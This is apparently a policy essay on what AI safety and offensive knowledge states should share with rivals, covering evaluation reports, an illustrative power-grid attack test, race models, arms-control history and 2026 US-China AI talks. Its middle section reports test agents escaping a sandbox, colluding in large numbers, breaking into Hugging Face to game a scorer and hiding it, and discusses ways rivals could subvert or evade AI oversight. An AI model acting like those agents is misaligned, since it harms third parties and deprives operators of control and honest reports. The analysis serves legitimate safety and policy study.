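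The ratings are judgements, and each covers a broad category. Evaluations, for example, include both tests for biased language and tests for attacks on a dam, though the dam tests are far more sensitive. The ratings also don't account for the benefits of sharing. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that the rival doesn't already know, so the rival won't learn much from them about making models safe either. They are useful mostly because both sides follow the same procedure, for instance by reporting an accident quickly and in terms the other side understands.

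The disclosing state may also learn from its rival. RAND observed in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to set up such a system. China's experience could therefore help the United States.

### A test for attacks on a power grid

Evaluations of offensive ability are the hardest case, because a state that wants its rival to test dangerous models must decide how much to reveal about its own tests. Suppose this state wants to know whether its new model could help someone cut off a region's electricity. Its testers build a copy of a power company's network, with the office computers, the control room and the devices that open and close switches in substations. They give the model 20 tasks, from stealing an engineer's password to opening switches while the control room's screens still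 look normal. A program checks whether the model completed each task.

At first the model completes 4 of the 20 tasks. The testers then give it better tools, more time and a way to check its own work, and it completes 11. Their report lists the weaknesses the model used.

The state can tell its rival that it runs such tests, and at what stage. This reveals very little, since any government with strong models is likely to worry about the grid. The state can also share general standards for testers, such as keeping the copied network separate from the real one, trying the model with its safeguards switched off, and deciding before the test what score would be too dangerous and how to respond if the model reaches it.

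The format of the report is safe to share as well. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, recommend that evaluation reports describe:

- the version of the system
- the environment and how the system interacts with it
- the task
- the elicitation procedure
- what counts as success
- the assumptions that connect the result to a real danger

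Both sides could use this list as a form, which would make their results easier to compare. But a completed form would contain the task and the elicitation procedure, which the state should keep secret. It can share the blank form, or a completed one with those entries removed.

The tasks are sensitive for two reasons. If the copied network resembles the state's real grid, the rival learns how that grid works. Even if it doesn't, the rival could use the tasks to train its own model, as it could with any automatically scored test network. RAND also warns of this risk. Changing the names of the power stations would protect the real grid but not stop the rival from training on the tasks.

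The failures the test uncovered are sensitive too. A list of the weaknesses that let the model reach the substations would be a guide to attacking any grid that shares them. The nine tasks the model did not complete would show the rival where its own model needs improvement and which defences still work against the state's model. If a weakness is in equipment that both countries buy, the state could report it to the manufacturer, which could fix it for everyone. The rival would become safer without seeing the test, although the state would lose a way into the rival's grid.

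The methods that raised the score from 4 to 11 are closest to acquisition knowledge. A rival with a similar model could apply them the same day and perhaps get a similar improvement without further training. A rival that learned only the two scores would still have reason to think its own model can do much more than it has so far.

The final score is harder to classify. If the state publishes a score of 11 out of 20 on an invented grid, it shows how strong its model is, which it may want to do anyway. If the testers copied the real grid, the same score also shows how badly that grid is protected. A state that wants to publish scores should test on an invented grid and keep the results from the real one secret. The same distinction would apply to any exchange of testing practices between governments, such as the one proposed in November 2026.

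### Tests that neither side can see into

A state might also let its rival use the test without seeing its tasks. Bengio and colleagues describe evaluation systems in which the tester cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see exactly which tests the tester runs. They consider such systems possible but say few evaluators have implemented them and much of the engineering remains to be done.

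For the power grid, the rival could place its model in a sealed computer system that contains the state's 20 tasks. Ten attempts at each task would make 200 runs, which is enough for a rough estimate of the model's ability but probably far too few to train it, especially if the system reports only a total score and deletes everything else. Limiting the number of runs would therefore remove much of the danger that the rival could use the test to train its model.

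The rival would still have to trust the sealed system with its model, and might well suspect a backdoor. It would also risk revealing to the disclosing state how strong the model is. A government might take these risks with a civilian model already on sale, but would be unlikely to take them with a secret model built for attack. Blind testing therefore looks most useful for commercial models, which outsiders can already test most easily.

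### The optimistic view

The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, is more hopeful about sharing. It came out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, and its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. The Consensus argues that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". Nobody, it argues, benefits from AI accidents or from helping criminals, and a few bad incidents could turn people against the technology everywhere. Its examples of suitable subjects are certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations.

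AI developers have been compared with Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share safety information. The comparison works well for ordinary failures, such as a model that deletes a customer's files, but less well for offensive AI. A report on how a model broke into one network may help a rival state break into another, whereas Boeing does not have to fear that Airbus will use a report on a faulty door to attack it. Both companies also answer to aviation regulators, while states have no such authority above them.

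The contributors' own priorities for cyber misuse carry very different risks:

- **Shared reporting of serious incidents** is fairly safe if governments leave out technical details until the software's supplier has repaired the flaw.
- **Harder tests of offensive ability** have the same problem as the power-grid test, since a rival could train on them.
- **Retraining open models for harm**, to find out how dangerous they could become, produces a method for making them dangerous. The testers can share a warning about the model but should probably keep the method secret.
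- **Faster repair of software flaws** helps defenders everywhere and gives an attacker little.

Even helping a rival repair flaws faster reduces a state's ability to attack it. In the earlier example, teaching the rival to repair 20% of the flaws each month instead of 10% would cut the state's stock of exploitable flaws from 200 to 100. A government that cares mostly about its own defence could accept this, especially if its networks run the same software and benefit from the same repairs. One that relies on cyber attacks may prefer its rival's networks to stay weak, so it could withhold even safety knowledge that has no offensive use.

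The Consensus allows for much of this. It refers to what is "often" in everyone's interest and makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which would cover most acquisition knowledge. Its contributors also describe it as a scientific document, not a policy. Many of them work in research, where sharing is normal and brings recognition, so they may give less weight to military risks than a defence ministry would. Defence ministries, however, tend to classify too much, and may restrict even a harmless reporting form because its heading includes the word "cyber".

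The case for sharing safety knowledge is strongest when the rival's failure would hurt the state sharing it and the knowledge is already partly public. For example, criminals anywhere can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and many of the best of these models are Chinese, so the United States would benefit if Chinese companies became better at making safeguards that survive tampering.

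Bengio and colleagues also recommend shared filters that keep information about weapons out of training data. These filters are among the hardest safeguards to remove after a model is released, because the model never learns the material. Sharing the general technique seems sensible, but a developer could use a precise filter to collect the documents it was meant to exclude. For the most dangerous subjects, a state might therefore do better to offer to check a rival's data than to hand over the filter.

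## When a rival could use an AI's evasion of oversight as a weapon

An AI model can exceed the limits its developers set even if they kept dangerous material out of its training. An AI system evades oversight when it escapes the monitoring or restrictions of the people responsible for it. Researchers who study how to prevent this also learn how it happens, so a state with this knowledge has to decide whether to share it as safety knowledge or hide it as offensive knowledge.

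An AI that escapes oversight endangers its operator first, unlike most offensive knowledge, which endangers the attacker's chosen target. The AI runs on the operator's computers, often with access to the operator's files and accounts, and the operator no longer knows what it is doing. A government that built such a system to use against its enemies would therefore be exposed to it before they were.

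### Why a rival's loss of control is bad for everyone

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A system with the wrong goals could do great damage without being hostile, for instance by using up resources that people need. Power and the ability to keep running would help it achieve almost any goal. If it were much cleverer than its makers, they could not rely on switching it off, and the damage would spread beyond their country.

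Every state therefore has a reason to tell its rivals how to keep AI under control, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues expect that if one state found and shared methods for doing this, others would probably adopt them.

Under Grieco's formula, this argument is strongest for disasters that cross borders. Suppose that sharing a control method cuts the rival's chance of losing control from 4% to 2%, and that a loss of control would do 1,000 units of harm to each side. Each side then gains 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Because the gains are equal, the disclosing state should share the method however much it fears the rival. But if the accident would do 1,000 units of harm to the rival and only 200 to the disclosing state, the gains are 20 and 4. Sharing is then worth 4 − 16k to the disclosing state, which should share only if k, its sensitivity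 to the gap in gains, is below 0.25. The argument is weaker for the failures of present systems, many of which mainly hurt the company that runs them.

A rival might also hope to benefit from an escape. Rendall and colleagues mention researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped superintelligence could offer its help to foreign governments with little to lose. Accepting seems unwise, because the government would then depend on a system that had already escaped its previous operators.

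A better objection to sharing control methods is that they make powerful AI usable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a state can gain a decisive advantage from AI only if it stays in control of its leading systems. They use this to argue against racing, but it also implies that a state which shares control methods may give its rival the last thing it needs to gain that advantage. Without those methods, a cautious rival might have kept its strongest model switched off.

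This objection depends on whether the rival would wait. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. If the rival would go ahead anyway, the disclosing state is safer when the rival knows how to keep control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype. It ran them as agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

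At OpenAI's request, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another without permission, and that 700 of them took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents did this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get credit for answers they had not properly earned. They also tried to hide what they had done.

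This is good evidence that agents can act outside their authority, even in large numbers, without any state directing them, but much weaker evidence that a state could direct them. The agents attacked Hugging Face because that seemed likely to improve their score. A rival that wanted them to attack a power station, or to wait for an order, would have needed more control over them than OpenAI had.

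The conditions were also unusual. The models ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, some of the problems may have been impossible to solve, and the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers in charge. OpenAI says it has since improved the monitoring. But a secret military programme would probably also switch off ordinary safeguards during tests, to measure how well its models could attack.

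AI agents can breach systems in other countries by mistake. According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is an American ally, and a similar breach of a Chinese ministry could have caused a much more serious dispute.

No one has shown that a rival gained anything from these incidents. A rival could gain if an AI evaded oversight in a way that mainly hurt the disclosing state. Four scenarios of this kind seem plausible enough to consider.

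### Subverting an AI that the state relies on

Suppose the disclosing state uses an AI system to sort intrusion warnings from all its ministries, and its rival makes the system overlook some of them. The state keeps trusting the system and bears the risk, while the rival operates unnoticed.

The rival would need some way to influence the system, a good understanding of how it behaves, and enough control to get a particular result. The first of these is the least far-fetched. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate leading AI systems, and they worry that officials who overlook this will rely on AI too much in a crisis.

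General research on why models escape control would add little to what a capable rival already knows. A study of the state's own system, or of the commercial model it is built on, would add much more. With such a study, the rival could skip much of the trial and error, including failed attempts that might have alerted the state.

Rendall and colleagues also warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. The state would then overestimate its chances of winning and might refuse a settlement that both sides would prefer to war, as in Fearon's account. The rival could correct the state's mistake only by revealing the attack, and the state would then repair the damage.

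However, a rival would find it hard to control what a subverted AI does, because a system that stops obeying its owner does not automatically obey the owner's enemy, and the rival can seldom test its methods on the real system. The state that owns the AI can also check its work with a second system built by different people and leave important decisions to humans. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury Secretary, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. How much human involvement helps depends on whether those people have the time and information to overrule the AI.

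### Learning where oversight is weak

A rival might begin without an attack, by learning which of the state's AI systems nobody watches closely or how long staff take to respond to an alarm. To benefit, it would also need a way to act on what it had learned, such as a dishonest employee or a capable agent of its own.

Sharing makes the biggest difference when the information is specific to one laboratory. A rival with good researchers can independently discover general facts about controlling AI, but it cannot deduce how a particular foreign laboratory organises its night shift.

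AI companies already have to judge how much to publish about AIs evading oversight. In its August report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Forlini notes that the report contained no code and left out the researchers' instructions to the agents, whereas Hugging Face had published a more technical account in July. Chinese officials could read both. OpenAI hoped that its lessons would help the rest of the industry. Because it had already changed its monitoring, publishing them in August gave away less than it would have in July.

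The main limit on this scenario is that such knowledge goes out of date once the state repairs the weakness, just as it would for a single software flaw. A state can therefore repair the weakness first and share the lesson afterwards. This works less well when the weakness is a human habit, because staff who have learned to ignore frequent false alarms may keep ignoring them long after their managers have bought better software.

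### Placing agents in the state's networks

A rival could also put its own AI agents into the disclosing state's networks. The agents would have to get in, avoid detection by the state's defenders, and still do what the rival wants after weeks of work there. This is mostly ordinary espionage with better tools, and knowing how to build a strong attack model would help the rival more than knowing about oversight. Knowing how the state supervises its own agents would still help, because defenders may find it hard to notice one foreign agent among thousands of legitimate ones. Hiding a backdoor in a joint research project could give the rival another way in.

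The state's AI programme may be the most tempting target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cyberattacks, or the threat of them, could stop a leading developer from pulling far ahead. They add that developers might learn to use AI to block such attacks reliably, and that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

In this scenario the agent is again a danger to its operator. The rival has to build an agent that works well unobserved and then trust it to behave that way only abroad. If the rival supervises the agent closely, defenders could detect the contact between them. If it leaves the agent alone, it may not notice that the agent has stopped following instructions. Testing would be a problem too, since an agent good at hiding from foreign monitors might also be able to hide from its makers.

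Such skill may also be slow to arrive, given that GPT-6 Astra showed no improvement in Irregular's evasion tests.

### Blaming an AI that acted alone

A government could order an attack and then claim that one of its AI systems had acted by itself. To be believed, it would need a plausible record of imperfect control over its AI systems, and it would have to hide all evidence of the order. Detailed knowledge of real accidents would help it invent a convincing one, although public reports already provide some of that knowledge.

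Such a claim would be very hard to check. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Hugging Face suspected an AI agent had acted on its own. The company still did not know who was responsible when it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. CyberScoop quotes Hugging Face as saying that it did not know which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was a model on a company's servers or an open one that anybody could run.

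OpenAI did not know who was responsible either. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack had peaked, and admitted responsibility the next day. Even then, the two companies gave materially different accounts of how the agents had got in.

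These two American companies were working together, and Hugging Face's chief executive quickly said he believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. A rival government would have less reason to be generous, and it might not have a week. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion was not deliberate. The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but a government that had attacked deliberately could use it to lie.

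An investigation might not settle the matter. Suppose that the victim initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. It searches for an order and finds none. An accident would never leave such evidence, and a careful attacker would avoid leaving it nine times out of ten. The chance of a deliberate attack then becomes:

(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.28

The search has barely changed the estimate. The target and the timing are more informative. If the agents entered a military network in the middle of a crisis, and this was ten times as likely in a deliberate attack as in an accident, the chance that the attack was deliberate rises from 28% to about 79%. That makes the excuse less useful to an attacker, but a government whose AI really did go astray in a crisis would also have great trouble persuading anyone that it was an accident.

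In the newspaper article *防止一场人工智能世界大战* ("Preventing an AI world war"), Yang and Zhang (2026) worry both that the victim might retaliate for an accident and that a deliberate attacker might escape blame.

However, a government that uses this excuse admits that it cannot control its own AI. If the system was a military one, it also admits that no human took part in a decision that the November agreement reserves for humans. The victim can answer that a state is responsible for whatever its systems do, and retaliate anyway. Each further claim of an accident would also be harder to believe.

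Yang and Zhang think states may show restraint because they deal with each other repeatedly and because even the country with the best models remains open to attack. They cite as a precedent a 2015 understanding between Presidents Obama and Xi that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Recorded attacks by groups traced to China fell sharply afterwards, but Yang and Zhang acknowledge that the fall had begun before the agreement and may have reflected changes within China's military and cyber agencies.

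### How likely such an attack is

Shared knowledge about evasion leads to a successful attack only if five conditions all hold. The chances in this table are invented, and each one assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| An AI system has the ability to evade the oversight in question | 0.8 |
| The rival can direct that ability | 0.4 |
| It reaches the target | 0.3 |
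| The target's defences fail | 0.4 |
| The attack would have failed without the shared knowledge | 0.3 |

Multiplying the five chances gives 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0115, or about 1%. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to put the first chance high and the second much lower. Without the last condition, the result would be nearly 4%, so on these figures most successful attacks would have happened even if the state had shared nothing. The conditions fit the false excuse only loosely, because for that excuse to work, the AI's ability to act alone only has to be believable.

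Multiplying five separately estimated chances may give a figure that is much too low, because the conditions tend to occur together. A rival skilled enough to direct an AI is also more likely to reach the target and defeat its defences. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and that the second, third and fourth chances are 0.7, 0.55 and 0.7 for a skilled rival and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1 for an unskilled one. The averages are still 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, but the overall chance rises to about 3.2%, nearly three times as high.

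One connection lowers the overall chance, because skilled rivals need less help. If they needed the shared knowledge for only 10% of their successful attacks, and unskilled rivals needed it for 50% of theirs, the overall chance would fall back to about 1.1%. The most worrying rival is therefore one that can do nearly everything itself and lacks only the piece the state is about to share, much like the thieves who are "almost there" in Gilli and Gilli's work on stolen weapons designs.

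A 1% chance of an attack can also be too high if the harm would be enormous. In the earlier example, sharing a control method had a benefit of 20 to the disclosing state because it made a disaster in the rival's laboratories less likely. If an attack would do harm of 1,000 on the same scale, a 1.15% chance of one is an expected loss of 11.5, and sharing is still worthwhile. If the harm would be more than about 1,700, for instance because the attack disabled the state's nuclear command, the expected loss would exceed the benefit of sharing.

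Rendall and colleagues argue that people should not dismiss a threat as improbable merely because it is hard to imagine, and that it would be foolish to ignore one that could do this much harm, even if it is probably unfounded. They are writing about loss of control, where this is a reason to share knowledge, but the same argument applies equally to an attack on nuclear command, where it is a reason for secrecy. The size of the possible harm therefore cannot settle whether to share knowledge without some judgement about which disaster that knowledge makes more or less likely.

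That judgement will often favour sharing a general method of keeping AI under control, because the method makes the rival's own systems safer and is of limited use against anyone else's. But a list of unrepaired gaps in the state's own oversight would do almost nothing to make the rival's AI safer, so even a 1% chance of disaster is reason enough to keep it secret.

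## What secrecy costs both sides

A state loses almost nothing by hiding a list of unrepaired gaps in its own defences, but it loses much more by hiding its whole AI programme, including how strong the models are and how fast they improve. A rival that cannot see the programme has to guess, and it will probably guess high, because underestimating a weapon could lose it a war while overestimating one only wastes money. The rival then speeds up its own programme and hides that too. The first state may end up in more danger than if it had published its results, so even a government that cares only about its own safety has reason to worry about broad secrecy.

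### How precautions alarm a rival

The political scientist John Herz named this trap the security dilemma in 1950. One state arms itself to feel safe. Its neighbours cannot be sure that it only wants safety, so they arm too, and all of them end up poorer and no safer. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the trap is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

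Offensive AI is very hard to tell apart from defensive AI, because a model that finds flaws in a state's own power grid can also find them in its rival's. The rival sees the same chip purchases and recruitment either way. Nobody yet knows whether AI makes attacking easier than defending.

Secrecy also encourages spying that looks like an attack. The less a state publishes, the more its rival has to learn by breaking into its networks. If the state discovers a break-in, it may not be able to tell whether the rival came to read documents or to prepare sabotage, because both begin the same way.

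Secrecy can drive an arms race. Suppose two states each want to match the other but can estimate the other's strength only to within a factor of two. State A has a strength of 10. State B has to allow for 20, so it builds up to 20. A then has to allow for 40. If they could measure each other exactly, both would stop at 10. Real governments run out of money or chips, and some would accept being a little behind, but uncertainty still pushes both sides to build more.

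In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his long-range missiles while keeping their number secret, and American intelligence warned that he could have hundreds by the early 1960s. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the Americans lowered their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then the United States had begun a large missile programme that eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Secrecy hid how weak the Soviet force was at a time when the Americans might have destroyed it, but it also helped to create a much stronger opponent.

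### Knowing how far a rival has come

Hidden programmes may lead to exaggerated fears, but formal models of technology races suggest that telling a rival the truth sometimes alarms it instead of calming it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

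When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

The leader chooses the highest safety level that won't tempt the other team to cut corners and overtake it. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4, that level is 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If the lead is only 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

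The table gives the average chance of disaster under these rules for two teams, each equally likely to have any capability between zero and the maximum shown.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another and about themselves. The top row fits this well. Two teams that discover they are nearly level both skimp on safety, which they would not have done if neither had known where it stood. The bottom row is a partial exception, because public knowledge is safer than private knowledge there. A leader that can see it is far ahead can be careful, while one that knows only its own capability has to allow for the possibility that a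 rival is close behind.

The model assumes that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this by adding luck. If the two states' performances, after subtracting safety, are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability:

P = e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins about 60% of the time if m is 2 and about 98% of the time if m is 20.

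In this version, disclosure leads states to compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but to skimp on safety to win if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is usually stronger, so public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one, because the competitors already know what to do. Recent AI progress looks much like that, and public estimates of the lag between American and Chinese models are in months. So the two countries may be in a decisive race, the kind that disclosure does least to calm. But a decisive race needs a prize that the winner can keep, and it is not obvious that a four-month lead in cyber attack brings one.

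The atomic bomb offers some evidence on both sides. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But when American investigators found documents in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, the United States continued its project. By then the government had other reasons to want the weapon, including the war with Japan. The news about Germany came too late to change much, which is an argument for disclosing early if a state discloses at all.

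### Knowing how it got there

Both of these models hold capabilities fixed and vary only who can see them, so neither side can gain capabilities by learning from the other. The results therefore apply to publishing test scores, but not directly to publishing training methods.

If a leader in the first model shared its methods, the rival's capability would rise and the capability gap, Δ, would shrink. With an enmity of 0.5, narrowing the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%, as in the earlier calculation. This is a reason to keep methods secret even if the rival would never attack.

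A preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reaches a less simple answer. In their model the competitors' knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, and each side can see how much the other has. In every period a state can wait, use a modest version of the technology that it understands well, or use a stronger version that is more likely to cause a shared disaster. The laggard behaves in one of two ways:

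- If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is so far behind that it has little hope of winning, it waits. The shared risk rises if it catches up.
- If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky version. The shared risk falls if it catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble in order to compete.

Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up. A runner who is slightly behind may decide that cutting a corner is the only way to win.

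A leader facing a hostile, capable and desperate laggard might therefore reduce the chance of a disaster by sharing some of its methods. This is probably the most radical argument against secrecy, because it applies even to knowledge of how to build the capabilities. But the leader would still give up much of its chance of winning. The disaster in the model also harms both states equally, and the model leaves out what the rival could do to the leader with a working attack system. A leader that cares mostly about being attacked would want to make the laggard less desperate in another way, such as by promising limits on how it would use its lead, if it could make the promise believable.

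Stafford and colleagues also find that enmity never lowers the risk of disaster and often raises it. In their example, an American weapons project would be unlikely to make Britain cut corners but might well make Russia do so. If broad secrecy makes two governments more hostile, it raises the risk in this way too, whatever its effect on the gap between them.

### Inspections that reveal too much

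Two states in a security dilemma could agree to limit their attack programmes and let inspectors check. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) explain why few states manage this. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help the other side to attack. A deal is possible only if inspectors can detect cheating without seeing more than each state can safely reveal.

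After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing the inspectors. Its government feared, with some reason, that a thorough inspection would show the United States how Iraq's leaders protected themselves. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen to Iraqi security services. Washington took Iraq's secrecy as a sign that it was still hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely because of weapons that no longer existed.

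The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem in 1972 when they agreed to limit their long-range missile launchers. Each could count most of the other's launchers by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors to its bases. By counting launchers, each side could check that the other was keeping to the agreement without learning much about how to defeat its missiles.

Offensive AI gives inspectors no convenient object to count. A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot see whether the computers in it are training a model to write software or to attack networks. To find out, an inspector would have to look at the training data, the practice tasks and the way the developer scores them, which make up most of what a rival would need to know to build the same capability. Inspectors could measure computing power much more safely, but a large civilian model might use just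 as much of it. At present, then, exposing a cheat seems to require more openness than either side could allow. New technical checks might change this. An automatic system could report whether a training run contained forbidden tasks and reveal little else, but both sides would have to trust the system and agree on a list of tasks.

### The Baruch Plan

Even states that accept inspection may disagree about what should happen first. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for nuclear control to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines onwards, and would have the right to inspect every country. No state could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would release its knowledge in stages as the controls were set up. Once they were working,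 it would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the rest of its knowledge.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

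Each order suited the side that proposed it. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while only the United States had bombs, and the inspectors would have found the factories that American bombers would target. The Soviet Union would also have had to stop its own project and trust the Americans to keep their promise. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs with no way to know whether the Soviet Union was building some.

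American behaviour during the talks did not help. In July 1946 the US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and in August Congress passed a law that barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain. Some American officials had wanted a different policy. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the outgoing secretary of war, urged President Truman to approach Moscow directly, because he thought negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet distrust.

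The secret at the centre of the dispute was also worth less than the Americans believed. Klaus Fuchs had already given Moscow a description of the bomb, so the United States was offering something that the Soviet Union partly had. A government that offers its AI methods in exchange for controls could also overvalue them, because it may not know what its rival has stolen.

A more open American policy might still not have produced a deal, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb project in August 1945 and probably wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. A plan in smaller steps, with each side giving up something of similar value at every stage, would at least have required less trust from both. Such steps are easier to design for mines and factories than for knowledge, because a state can reopen a mine but can't take back what its rival has learned.

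### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom, a philosopher who had worked on the race model, looked separately at openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought it was a mistake to ask whether openness is good in general.

He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so secrecy prevents uses that would have done the inventor little or no harm. Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes, whereas a secret programme has only its own staff, who may have reasons to keep quiet. Both points apply to a state's AI programme, whose engineers cannot ask foreign colleagues why a training run keeps failing.

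He was more worried about the longer term. If everyone can see the leading developer's code and research, the others stay close behind it. A developer that is a year ahead could spend six months making its system safer and still finish first, but one that is a month ahead could not. Openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, might therefore force developers to choose between safety and winning. By contrast, he thought openness about safety techniques and goals was likely to be good in both the short and long term.

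This gives a state a reason to hide its methods that doesn't depend on its rival's intentions. The reason holds only if the state would spend its lead on safety, and a government that announces it must win at all costs gives its rival no reason to believe it would. The lead also has to last long enough to be useful, and four to seven months is not long for finding out why a very capable system misbehaves.

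Governments usually give too little attention to Bostrom's point about goals. A state can say what it would do with a decisive lead, and what it would refuse to do, without revealing anything about how its models work. Such statements are easy to make, so a rival will discount them. But a state could make them more credible by accepting burdens it would otherwise avoid, such as letting outside experts check how it controls the use of its models.

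### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, tried to talk about the dangers of AI without sharing the technology, but they started slowly. According to Choi's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, a Korean article that relies on the *South China Morning Post*, they planned formal talks after a summit in May but disagreed about the scope and timetable. Their first discussion of AI became part of economic talks in New York between Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier.

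In September Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next in November. The Straits Times found that the two governments described the results in similar terms, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to the name, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI.

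According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which comes close to describing the security dilemma.

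The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reported that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It did not mention the incident channel, the exchange of testing practices or any limit on military AI. It is unclear whether the two sides exchanged any testing practices.

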